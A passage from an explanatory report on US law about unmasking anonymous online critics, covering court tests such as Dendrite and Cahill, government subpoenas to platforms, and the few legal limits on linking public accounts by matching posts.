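5. The court then weighs the user's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite failed because it had no adequate evidence that the posts had harmed it.

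In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Supreme Court of Delaware kept the earlier requirements of notice to the user and evidence from the plaintiff, but dropped the separate weighing of interests. A town councillor had sued over comments on a local website, and the court dismissed the case because no reasonable reader would have read the comments as statements of fact. When the user is only a witness, some courts instead apply the test from *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (2001), under which they consider, among other things, whether the information is central to the case and unavailable elsewhere.

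These tests stop people from filing a weak lawsuit just to learn a critic's name. If Ines's school tried to identify her over a forum post calling its exam timetable cruel, it would probably fail, because that is an opinion. But the tests do not guarantee anonymity. In 2022 a federal court in California ordered the employer review site Glassdoor to identify people who had criticised a toy company, which wanted to sue them in New Zealand.

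### Government demands to unmask critics

Criminal investigators have to meet a lower standard. In 2017 a federal appeals court made Glassdoor tell a grand jury who had written certain reviews. The grand jury was investigating fraud by a government contractor. The reviewers were possible witnesses and had done nothing wrong. The court asked only whether the investigation was in good faith.

Government agencies can also send administrative subpoenas, which they issue without asking a judge. A company can refuse to comply, and the agency then has to go to court to enforce the subpoena. But if the company complies without telling the user, no court considers the user's rights.

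In 2017 US Customs and Border Protection used a law about records of imported goods to demand that Twitter reveal who ran an account critical of the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew the demand the next day. An internal watchdog later criticised how the agency had been using this power.

The practice returned on a larger scale. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security demanded details of Instagram and Facebook accounts that reported on immigration raids, again under the customs law. The people running one set of accounts in Pennsylvania challenged the demand with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and the department withdrew it in January 2026, before the judge ruled. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the department had sent hundreds of such subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord in the preceding months, and that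 some companies had complied with some of the subpoenas. The department says it needs the information to protect its officers.

Withdrawing a demand protects the user who challenged it, but it means no court decides whether such demands are lawful. The department can still send the same demand about someone who has no lawyer.

### Matching public posts without an order

All these protections apply only when someone demands information that another party holds. A person who links two public accounts with an encoder makes no such demand, so the tests from *Dendrite* and *Cahill* do not apply. No platform receives a subpoena, no judge checks whether the searcher has a valid claim, and Ines gets no notice or chance to object.

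The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an employer, a journalist or a former partner can try to identify a pseudonymous writer without violating it. Someone who wants to sue the writer may need more evidence than a match between accounts, and may still have to ask a court for the platform's records. An employer who wants to dismiss the writer can act on the match alone, because most American employees have no contract that requires a good reason for dismissal.

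Few other American laws restrict the search itself. The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and California's privacy law excludes most information that people have made public themselves. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held at a preliminary stage that copying public profiles probably does not violate the main federal law against hacking. A website can still sue for breach of its terms, as LinkedIn later did successfully, but its users do not have that right.

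Government agencies face a few more limits when they match posts themselves. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how people use their First Amendment rights, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. An agency that withdrew a subpoena for a critic's identity to avoid a ruling could therefore try to identify the critic from public posts, without having to tell the critic or the platform.

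Most of the remaining protections in American law apply after a user has been exposed. Federal labour law prohibits many employers from punishing workers for discussing their working conditions with one another, even online. Stalking and harassment are crimes, and some states, including Illinois, let people sue those who publish their personal details to cause harm. To use any of these laws, Ines would have to know who had exposed her and prove what they did with the information. If she sued under her own name, even more people could learn about the forum account.
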